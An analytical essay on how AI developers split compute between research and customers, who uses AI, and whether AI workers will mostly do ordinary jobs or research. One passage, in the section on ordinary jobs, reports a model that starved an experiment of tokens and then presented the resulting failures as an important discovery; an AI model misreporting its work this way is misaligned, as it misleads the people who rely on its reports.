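A developer can also shift computing power between customers and research over the course of a day. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. When customers are asleep, the chips that serve them can do research at little extra cost. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours for this reason, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some R&D therefore runs on capacity that customers would not have used, and moving that capacity to customers would bring in little money unless they wanted more work done at night.

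### What R&D compute pays for

Most R&D compute does not train the models that developers release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of it went to final training runs, which are the runs that produce a released model. They started with the number of arithmetic operations in each run and converted it into money:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

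Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at 25% utilisation, takes about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million.

By this method, final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million. Most of that was probably for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, using 70,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $400 million.

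The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally. The estimates also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail or wait for one another. If final runs got twice as many operations per dollar as other R&D, a 10% share of spending would be about 18% of the operations.

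A developer may spend billions on R&D compute while people still design most of the experiments, so this spending doesn't show how much of the work AI does. Anthropic has published a rough measure of AI's share of its research. It estimated that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If R&D took two thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, AI-driven R&D would have used about 8% of the total.

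One week is a short period, and the result depends on what counts as AI-driven. Counting only the chips that run the agents would give a much lower figure than also counting those used for the experiments they launch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the amount of R&D that AI performs and the allocation of compute as separate measurements. That seems sensible, because AI could take over most research decisions with little change in how compute is allocated.

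### Frontier developers and everyone else

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could together do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The last column compares these estimates with Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

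| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

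The estimate for OpenAI is among the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips, using the mix of chip types Nvidia had sold and the power each type needs. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave a very similar figure of 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, which had an interest in how its rival looked. The memo said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. The order of magnitude is probably right, because one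 Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI presumes were for Anthropic.

Frontier AI is hard to separate from other uses of compute at Google and Meta. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Outside analysts estimate that Meta's compute was split about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees.

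The world total is uncertain too. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but it takes time to install chips and switch them on. If this takes three months, about 16 million were running. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were, and the five developers' median estimates add up to 51% of the total. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. It is much safer to conclude that somewhere between a third and two thirds was not used by these developers.

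Epoch AI gives only a partial breakdown of the remainder. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and roughly half of that served Google's cloud customers, recommender systems and other uses outside their frontier labs. Other likely users are smaller language model developers and companies that run open-weight models. AI systems for images, video, biology and robotics also need compute. Some of the remainder supports the leading developers indirectly. Cloud companies may have used up to 5% of the world's AI compute to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

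Chips can move between these groups quickly when one user values them more than another. In 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had expanded the deal and Anthropic expected its payments to reach $3.1 billion a month. xAI was developing its own frontier models and could have kept the chips. Renting them to a competitor fits the equal-return rule if Anthropic could earn more with them. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the chips could also move back.

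OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending, about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, if the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five.

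This would not require anyone else to give up chips. If the world total tripled every year for five years, even a group whose share fell from 80% to 20% would see its compute grow about 60-fold. Such growth would need far more investment than today, and Epoch AI doubts that it can continue without dramatic changes in the economy. If growth slows while the leading developers keep buying at the same pace, they will have to outbid cloud customers, advertisers and smaller developers for existing capacity. Some of this bidding may have begun, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in 2026.

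### Which customers use AI?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau's business survey, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These industries work mainly with text and code, which language models handle well. The survey doesn't measure how much each business uses AI, so a shop whose owner asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a software company that runs thousands of agents. It also leaves out government agencies.

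Spending is much more concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Fried reports that 250 customers paid it $10 million or more a year. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, paid Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter these payments were less than 0.1% of the companies' total expenses. Many companies can therefore use AI while it still does only a tiny part of their work. Their spending could grow a great deal if AI becomes able to do more of what they pay people for.

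Spending on AI is hard to trace to particular industries. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a hospital and a bank can both buy Claude through the same marketplace. Some direct customers may also build the model into products that they sell to other firms, so Anthropic's customer could be a software company even though the person using the product is an accountant.

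Some customers use AI to develop competing AI. Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. Distillation is AI research at another company, but Anthropic's accounts include it in customer demand. Research therefore uses a somewhat larger share of the world's compute than developers report as R&D.

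### Dollars, tokens and hours

Anthropic earned more from its models than any competitor in July 2026, even though it sold fewer tokens and charged more for them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'*. Developers therefore rank differently by revenue than by tokens. Comparisons of industries have the same problem, and counting hours of human work can produce a third ranking. In this invented example, each of three industries leads by one measure.

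| Industry | Price per million tokens | Spending | Tokens | Tokens per hour of human work | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $30 | $9 million | 0.3 trillion | 500,000 | 0.6 million |
| Software | $3 | $6 million | 2 trillion | 1,000,000 | 2 million |
| Call centres | $1 | $1 million | 1 trillion | 100,000 | 10 million |

Law firms spend the most because they buy an expensive model. Software companies use the most tokens, since their agents read large amounts of code and test their own work. AI replaces the most hours of human work in call centres, because a short conversation with a cheap model can do what would take an employee several minutes.

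The best measure depends on the question. Spending shows how much customers are willing to pay, and so which industries could outbid others for scarce chips. Hours of equivalent human work come closest to expressing AI labour as a number of workers, but they are the hardest to observe, because someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken, and for some tasks no employer would have hired a person. Tokens are a rough guide to the chips in use, though a token from a large model needs more computing than one from a small model.

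Even the right way to count chips depends on the work they do. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, but Li found that chips' capacity to run agents has grown faster than their arithmetic speed. A developer with mostly new chips can therefore run a larger share of the world's agents than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

### How human-level workers would differ

Some of the compute in these estimates is not used for AI labour. Without recommender systems, Meta would show posts in some simpler order rather than hire people to choose the next post for every user. Chips that run recommender systems take up data-centre space that could be used for AI workers, but their number is not evidence of how many AI workers advertising or social media would employ.

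How AI is used also depends on what it can currently do, and changes quickly when AI improves. Epoch AI describes explosive growth in demand for frontier models in early 2026, particularly for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Companies had wanted software written before then, but now they could give more of the work to AI.

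Other industries could see similar jumps when AI learns to do the last parts of a job. Suppose an insurance clerk's work has ten steps and AI can do eight of them. The insurer still needs the clerk, who might use AI for an hour a day. If AI learns the other two steps, the insurer can run AI workers around the clock and handle far more claims. AI can then do only a quarter more steps than before, but its use may grow many times over. Current usage figures therefore can't distinguish an industry with little demand for AI from one where AI can't yet finish the job.

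## Would most AI workers do ordinary jobs or research?

The leaders of AI companies mostly talk about research when they describe what AI will do for the world. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five ways that AI could benefit people, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". OpenAI's Sam Altman compares AI to the transistor, which spread to every part of the economy, but he expects AI's effect on science to be the largest.

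Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this view in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They agree that AI that could do all research, but did nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same AI would be worth more in ordinary jobs, such as shop work, property sales and IT support, and would earn most of its revenue there. They also expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. Even if they are wrong about this order, they could still be right that most AI workers would end up in ordinary jobs, because there is much more ordinary work than research.

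### How much growth comes from research?

The argument starts with how much research has contributed to growth in the past. Economists usually estimate this with growth accounting, which splits the growth in output per hour of work into three parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital + contribution of skills + TFP growth

Capital contributes when workers have more or better equipment, and skills contribute when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. TFP growth is whatever these two do not explain. It includes new technology, better management and the movement of workers to more productive firms. The table gives figures for American private businesses outside farming from 1987 to 2024, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

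| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour of work | 0.9 |
| (of which firms' own R&D) | (0.1) |
| Workers' skills | 0.3 |
| TFP | 0.9 |
| (of which spillovers from private R&D) | (0.2) |
| Total growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

Erdil and Barnett used figures for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour grew by 1.9% a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.8%. Private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points a year. Based on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), they credited publicly funded research with a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research contributed 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

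Erdil and Barnett find some support for these numbers in US spending. Capital accounts for about half of productivity growth and private R&D for about a tenth, and the United States invests roughly $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, so both ratios are about five to one. This match is weak evidence, though, because firms base their spending on what they expect to earn, and Erdil and Barnett themselves argue that most of the value of R&D goes to other people. If so, R&D should contribute more to growth than its share of spending suggests.

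The 0.2 points consist entirely of spillovers from research, which critics have said the accounts leave out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the figure covers what private R&D adds to the output of firms other than the one that paid for it. Erdil and Barnett left out what a firm gains from its own research, which counts as a return on capital. Including it adds 0.1 points. A 2024 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper lowers the contribution of government research from a quarter of TFP growth to a fifth, which makes little difference. The total comes to about 0.5 points out of 2.0, so research accounts for a quarter of growth instead of a fifth.

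The treatment of capital matters more, because growth accounting attributes a new machine to capital even if firms bought it only because an invention had made it worth buying. In standard growth models, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.7%, because firms respond by investing more. The 0.4 points from research therefore become nearly 0.7, or about a third of the growth in output per hour. Some of the remaining TFP growth also comes from firms adopting ideas that researchers produced earlier or in other countries. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that formal research has not driven most growth, but its contribution is likely well above 20%.

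### How many workers should research get?

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will create the most value by automating the work employers now spend the most on. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett also say that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, some five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Higher output could then allow more investment in capital, and producers could learn from experience as they made more. They expect growth to accelerate as a result, perhaps to ten times today's rate or higher.

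However, these effects are for percentage increases, and 1% more labour in general costs 20 times as much as 1% more research labour. If 1% more R&D raises output by 0.12%, spending the same money on research labour instead eventually adds about four times as much to output (20 × 0.12 / 0.6 = 4). The true advantage is smaller because R&D also needs equipment, but the argument's numbers still imply that the first additional workers would add more to output in research than in ordinary jobs. The advantage shrinks as more workers join research, since each new researcher adds less than the one before.

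A simplified example shows where the balance might lie. Suppose an economy has 1 million researchers and 20 million other workers, and then gains 99 million AI workers who are as good as people at both kinds of work. If the research workforce becomes *r* times as large and the rest of the workforce *n* times as large, while capital stays the same, output in the long run becomes

*r*^*ε* × *n*^0.6

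times as large, where *ε* is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more research. The table uses two values for *ε*. The lower one, 0.12, is Erdil and Barnett's estimate. The higher one, 0.3, is the value they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assume that research drives all TFP growth.

| Use of the 99 million AI workers | Output if *ε* = 0.12 | Output if *ε* = 0.3 |
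|---|---|---|
| All in ordinary jobs | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
| All in research | 1.7 times | 4.0 times |
| Best division | 3.8 times | 6.9 times |
| Research share of all workers at best division | 17% | 33% |

If all the AI workers had to do the same kind of work, ordinary jobs would be the better choice at the lower value and research at the higher one. The best division puts most workers in ordinary jobs in both cases, but raises research's share well above its initial 5%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the gains from research could take decades to arrive and no country has ever increased its research workforce a hundredfold.

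The example counts benefits to everyone, but owners of AI workers care about their own earnings. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, firms' own R&D contributes 0.1 points to growth through capital and another 0.2 through spillovers. This suggests that firms capture about a third of the value, though rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. If research paid its owners a third of what it was worth, the most profitable split would put only 6% of workers in research at the lower value of *ε*, and 14% at the higher one.

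Given these low shares, the case that owners will choose ordinary jobs for their AI workers is much stronger than the case that ordinary jobs help the economy most. Governments could fund some of the research that owners would not. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that US government research outside defence has had returns of 140% to 210%, which suggests that many worthwhile projects still lack funding.

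### Would abundant researchers change the pattern?

All of these estimates come from a period when researchers were scarce. Critics of Erdil and Barnett point out that it takes nearly three decades to raise and train a scientist, that few people can do the work, and that those who can concentrate for several hours a day at most. AIs doing research would not have these limits, so the past contribution of research might be a poor predictor of its future contribution.

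If AI only increased the number of researchers, the example above would already include most of the effect. The objection is more serious if AI researchers are also much better than human ones. A clerk's output rises roughly in proportion to talent, but a much more talented scientist may have ideas that a thousand ordinary scientists would never have, and growth statistics contain no information about researchers of that kind.

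Erdil and Barnett reply that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically speeding up science. They conclude that the steps of research depend on each other, so speeding up some of them helps only a little. The critics could accept this, because a small benefit from automating some steps doesn't show that automating all of them would also bring a small benefit. If a project takes ten months, four of which go to programming, an AI that did the programming instantly would cut it to six months. An AI that did every step a hundred times faster would cut it to three days. In AI research, a shortage of compute for experiments might still cause delays, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

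Economists who study growth are similarly divided. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.55% in total over ten years with Chad Jones's thought experiment in which AI replaces people in innovation and the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year. The two figures are for very different kinds of AI, since only Jones's scenario includes AI that can do a researcher's job.

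Another objection is that output is a poor measure of value. A cheap pill that replaced years of expensive cancer treatment could reduce health care spending, yet most patients would value it far more than a faster way to process invoices. This is a good reason not to take "most AI value" in the title of Erdil and Barnett's essay literally. Barnett has answered that the claim is about output, which automating research alone would raise by much less than automating labour broadly. Barnett adds that technological progress also needs infrastructure, tools and many workers who are not researchers.

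The objection affects what people should want AI workers to do more than what those workers will do. The owners of AI workers earn only what patients, insurers and governments pay for a cure, however valuable it is. If patients would pay far more for a longer life than they now spend on medicine, demand for AI workers in medical research could become very large, but that research would still have to compete with everything else people want to buy.

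### Can AI do a researcher's whole job?

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will be able to do all of a researcher's work before it can do most other jobs. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do from a US occupational survey and guessed which ones AI could do with abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code. They chose six:

- standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures
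- teaching medical and laboratory methods
- writing articles
- writing grant applications
- conferring with health departments and industry about safety standards
- advising doctors and other professionals

Only one of these, standardising doses, is among the five most important tasks. The survey scores each task's importance, and the six account for 40% of the total. The other eight include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing studies of disease. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 similarly sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations. Many of the tasks needed physical presence or complicated work on a computer.

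An AI that has mastered all these skills could probably do most ordinary jobs too, which is why Erdil and Barnett expect research to be automated late. However, AI could greatly increase the amount of research without doing every task itself, for example by planning studies and having human technicians prepare the samples. Of the eight tasks that Erdil and Barnett ruled out, only handling toxic materials, preparing samples and using equipment are clearly manual. Directing studies mostly requires planning and coordination over long periods, which AI could learn without a robot body. This doesn't settle how much laboratory work would still limit drug development.

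Medical science is also unusually physical, whereas mathematicians need no laboratory and AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Existing task lists are too vague to show how much of AI research AI can already do. For example, the official list for computer scientists includes analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for problems and keeping large groups of chips working. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human help. These ratings are subjective, and AI might eventually do research through different tasks.

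Critics give several reasons why AI research could be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Researchers can be useful even if they fail often, because one good idea makes up for many bad ones, while a surgeon needs to succeed nearly every time. The law also restricts AI research much less than medicine. AI companies understand their own work better than they understand other work, and they have detailed records of it to train AI on.

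### Did ordinary jobs come first?

By late 2026, AI could solve some research problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, yet it still failed at much ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems. AI has also produced important new proofs in theoretical computer science. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer, OpenAI reports that the same model scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task.

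Tests that imitate longer office projects are harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes one by Artificial Analysis in which AI must work through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the criteria.

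"Ordinary jobs first, research later" is therefore a poor description of mathematics. Erdil and Barnett's summary is more at fault here than their reasoning. They expected AI to do best at abstract reasoning, which makes up nearly all of mathematical research. But they mistakenly treated research as one kind of work, when some fields need far fewer skills besides abstract reasoning than most office jobs do.

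Outside mathematics, AI in 2026 still needed a lot of help with research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best results achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. The test used a single successful paper, and many human researchers would probably fail it too. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a much larger study, of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less original than people's, and they still needed human guidance.

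Epoch AI also tested AI on the work of its own staff, which combines research with more ordinary tasks. Stewart describes 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its employees. Work of that quality is less than 65% as useful as an employee's, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

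In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A busy manager could easily have believed it.

Newer models did not change the overall result in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on any task. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

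The October test suggests that how clearly a task is defined predicts the order better than whether it counts as research. Hong and colleagues found that AI did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that require judgement. They had to remove one task, making a basic chart, because AI usually got it right the first time and Epoch AI had begun using AI to do it. Both research and office work contain tasks of each kind. A proof is hard to find but has a clear standard of success, whereas even a junior employee often has to work out what a manager wants.

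Programming fits this pattern, and has advanced quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code, according to a headline in Linford's (2026) newsletter, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. Early testers for another newsletter, Latent Space, called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer. They also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers it the automated research intern he had wanted. But an intern still needs someone to choose the projects, and a company whose AI writes nearly all its code may still need people to decide what the code should do.

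Progress in ordinary jobs is also fast, although it started from a low level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. An MIT study used a lower standard, whether the work was usable without edits, and AI met it on about 65% of workplace tasks in late 2025. Its chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50% (Fortune, 2026). Employers who need only adequate work could therefore use AI for many more tasks than clients who expect professional quality could.

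So far, AI has had little effect on most companies' profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses before AI transforms science, but these have not yet happened on a large scale. AI has not fully taken over research either, so it is too early to judge their forecast. They will have been wrong about the order if AI starts to greatly speed up science while most companies' profits still show no effect.

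Even if most AI workers eventually do ordinary jobs, the most capable ones may not. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's impact is very uneven and will become more so, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. The paper's test covers fields such as chip design, biology, finance and AI self-improvement, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Cheaper models could do the ordinary jobs. Most AI workers might then work in offices and call centres, while the most expensive models, which need more compute per worker, were used much of the time for research.

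## Why would AI developers keep AI workers for their own research?

A bank that rents AI workers can use them only in its own business. The developer that made them can also put them to work on the next model. Serving customers brings in money now, while research may bring in more later. By the equal-return rule, a developer earns the most when its last unit of compute is worth the same in both uses:

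*m* = *G* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

Here *m* is the margin that the last unit of compute earns from customers today. *G* is the extra margin that the last unit of research compute will bring in later, *T* is the number of years until it does, and *r* is the annual return that investors require. Margin means revenue minus the costs of serving customers, excluding compute, which costs the same in either use. If the discounted gain from research is larger than *m*, the developer should move compute from customers to research.

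*G* depends on the size of the developer's business, because a better model can raise the earnings of every chip that serves customers. Compute can be measured in megawatts of electrical power, as data centre capacity is. In an invented example, the last megawatt of research raises next year's margin by $20,000 on each megawatt that serves customers. A developer with 1,000 megawatts serving customers gains $20 million, worth about $17 million today at a required return of 20%. One with 3,000 megawatts gains $60 million, worth $50 million today. If that last megawatt could instead earn $30 million from customers this year, the smaller developer should use it to serve customers and the larger one should use it for research.

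### What compute costs and earns

In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, the founder of the chip and data centre analysis firm SemiAnalysis put the usual cost of compute at $10 to $15 million per megawatt a year and said Anthropic's revenue had been as high as $50 million per megawatt. OpenAI lost money on each customer when it served GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips. At the new prices, a megawatt that serves customers earns enough to cover its own cost and that of almost three more, which the developer can use for research.

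These are one analyst's estimates, and they vary within the interview. He elsewhere puts current revenue at $30 to $40 million per megawatt for the leading developers, and at more than $60 million for Anthropic. Anthropic's filing for its share sale broadly supports his estimates: its customers paid more than $5 for every dollar of compute that served them. He thought OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

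The ratio of cost to revenue limits how much research a developer can pay for without outside money. If a megawatt of compute costs *p* and earns *R* from customers, the developer breaks even when a share *p*/*R* of its compute serves customers. It can therefore use at most a share 1 − *p*/*R* for research. The table leaves out salaries and all other costs, so the real limits are lower.

| Cost per megawatt | Largest research share if revenue is $50 million per megawatt | Largest research share if revenue is $100 million per megawatt |
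|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | 90% |
| $15 million | 70% | 85% |
| $25 million | 50% | 75% |
| $40 million | 20% | 60% |

Dylan Patel says developers have typically put 60% of their compute into research and training and 40% into serving customers. They can afford this split at the usual cost of compute, but not at the prices SpaceX has been charging. According to him, SpaceX was able to charge Anthropic and Google $25 to $40 million per megawatt because it had built data centres without finding a customer first and could offer the capacity immediately. Most builders can't do this because lenders want a signed customer before construction starts. He therefore expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

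SpaceX's price is nevertheless a better guide to *m* than Anthropic's average revenue. A developer that pays $25 million for one more megawatt must expect to gain at least that much by using it for customers or research.

### What makes research worth more

The gain from research includes the losses it prevents. Dylan Patel points out that anyone can download the open weights of Kimi, a Chinese model, run it on rented chips and earn more than the chips cost. A developer whose own model was no better than Kimi could probably not earn much more than that. Suppose falling behind cut a developer's annual income from $50 million per megawatt to $20 million. If it used 2,000 megawatts to serve customers, it would lose $60 billion a year. The shorter a developer's lead, the sooner it would fall behind if it stopped improving its models, so one with close rivals may have to do a great deal of research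 just to keep its present income.

Small differences in quality can also have large effects on revenue. If most customers with difficult work choose the best model, a slight improvement can win much of the market. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* argues that this encourages developers to go "all in", because anything that improves their chances even a little might be worth a lot. It cites Meta's alleged offers of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. It also compares developers to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. AI workers could bring similarly little benefit if two developers each ran a million of them mainly to stay ahead of the other.

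AI workers may also be better at AI research than at other jobs. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, argued this in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. An AI can practise programming and mathematics entirely on a computer and quickly find out whether an answer works, whereas an AI that practises driving may kill someone. Many copies can also learn a new technique at the same time, which matters in a field where the most useful methods may be only a year old. No human has long experience with those methods, so an AI has less catching up to do.

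Outside money lets a developer do more research than its customers pay for. Venture capital covered most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses until 2026, when Anthropic began to make a profit. Investors who accept a low return also lower the discount rate *r*, which raises the present value of research.

Capital might become more expensive if AI research became very productive. Shulman, quoted in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, reasons that investors who could double their capital in a short time would demand much higher returns from everyone. He expects the effect to appear first in the market values of AI companies and chip makers. Higher required returns would reduce the value of slow projects the most. At a required return of 50% a year, $100 that arrives in six months is worth $82 today, while $100 that arrives in three years is worth $30. An improvement to AI software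 that pays off within months could therefore still be worthwhile when a new chip factory was not.

### What makes research worth less

A developer gains less from an improvement when rivals copy it. If an improvement would add $5 million a year per megawatt for two years, but rivals match it after six months, the developer gets a quarter of the benefit. Copying also seems to need much less compute than leading. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have 100 to 200 megawatts each, whereas Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet the Chinese developers' models are not very far behind. Some of these models are trained on the answers of American models, so a developer also helps its competitors whenever it sells a model.

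Close competition therefore gives a developer a reason to do more research if its rival improves through its own research, and less if the rival waits and copies. The developer could protect its results by using a new model only inside the company, but it would then lose the revenue from releasing it.

Computing capacity used for research also can't serve customers. Dwarkesh Patel asked how investors would react if a developer with 20 gigawatts of capacity raised the share used for research from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt serving customers earned $100 billion a year, moving two gigawatts to research would seem to cost the developer $200 billion a year in revenue.

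The loss would be smaller than this, because a developer with less to sell can charge more. Before the move, 8 gigawatts earn $800 billion from customers. Cutting the capacity that serves them to 6 gigawatts reduces revenue by about $165 billion if the price elasticity of demand for this developer's models is 5, but by only about $73 billion if it is 1.5. At a required return of 20%, the extra research would have to add about $197 billion to the next year's margin in the first case and $88 billion in the second. A developer whose customers can't easily switch to a rival therefore loses less revenue by moving capacity to research. Customers are also useful for research, because their work shows where a model fails, and a developer that served very few of them would lose this information.

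The returns to research fall as a developer adds compute. Dylan Patel says the first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when Anthropic had gigawatts of capacity. Training one model in several data centres at once is difficult, and giving a model more practice problems does not always improve it. Most of the remaining compute goes to experiments, which he estimates take 50% of a typical developer's compute, compared with 10% for developing the models it releases. If researchers test their most promising ideas first, each additional experiment is likely to teach them less.

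Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of compute also limits what AI researchers can add. Chips that run an AI researcher can't be used for experiments, and human researchers may already have more good ideas than they can test. The article therefore argues that a developer should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. This condition seems too strict, because AI workers can also write code, find faulty experiments and make the chips run more efficiently.

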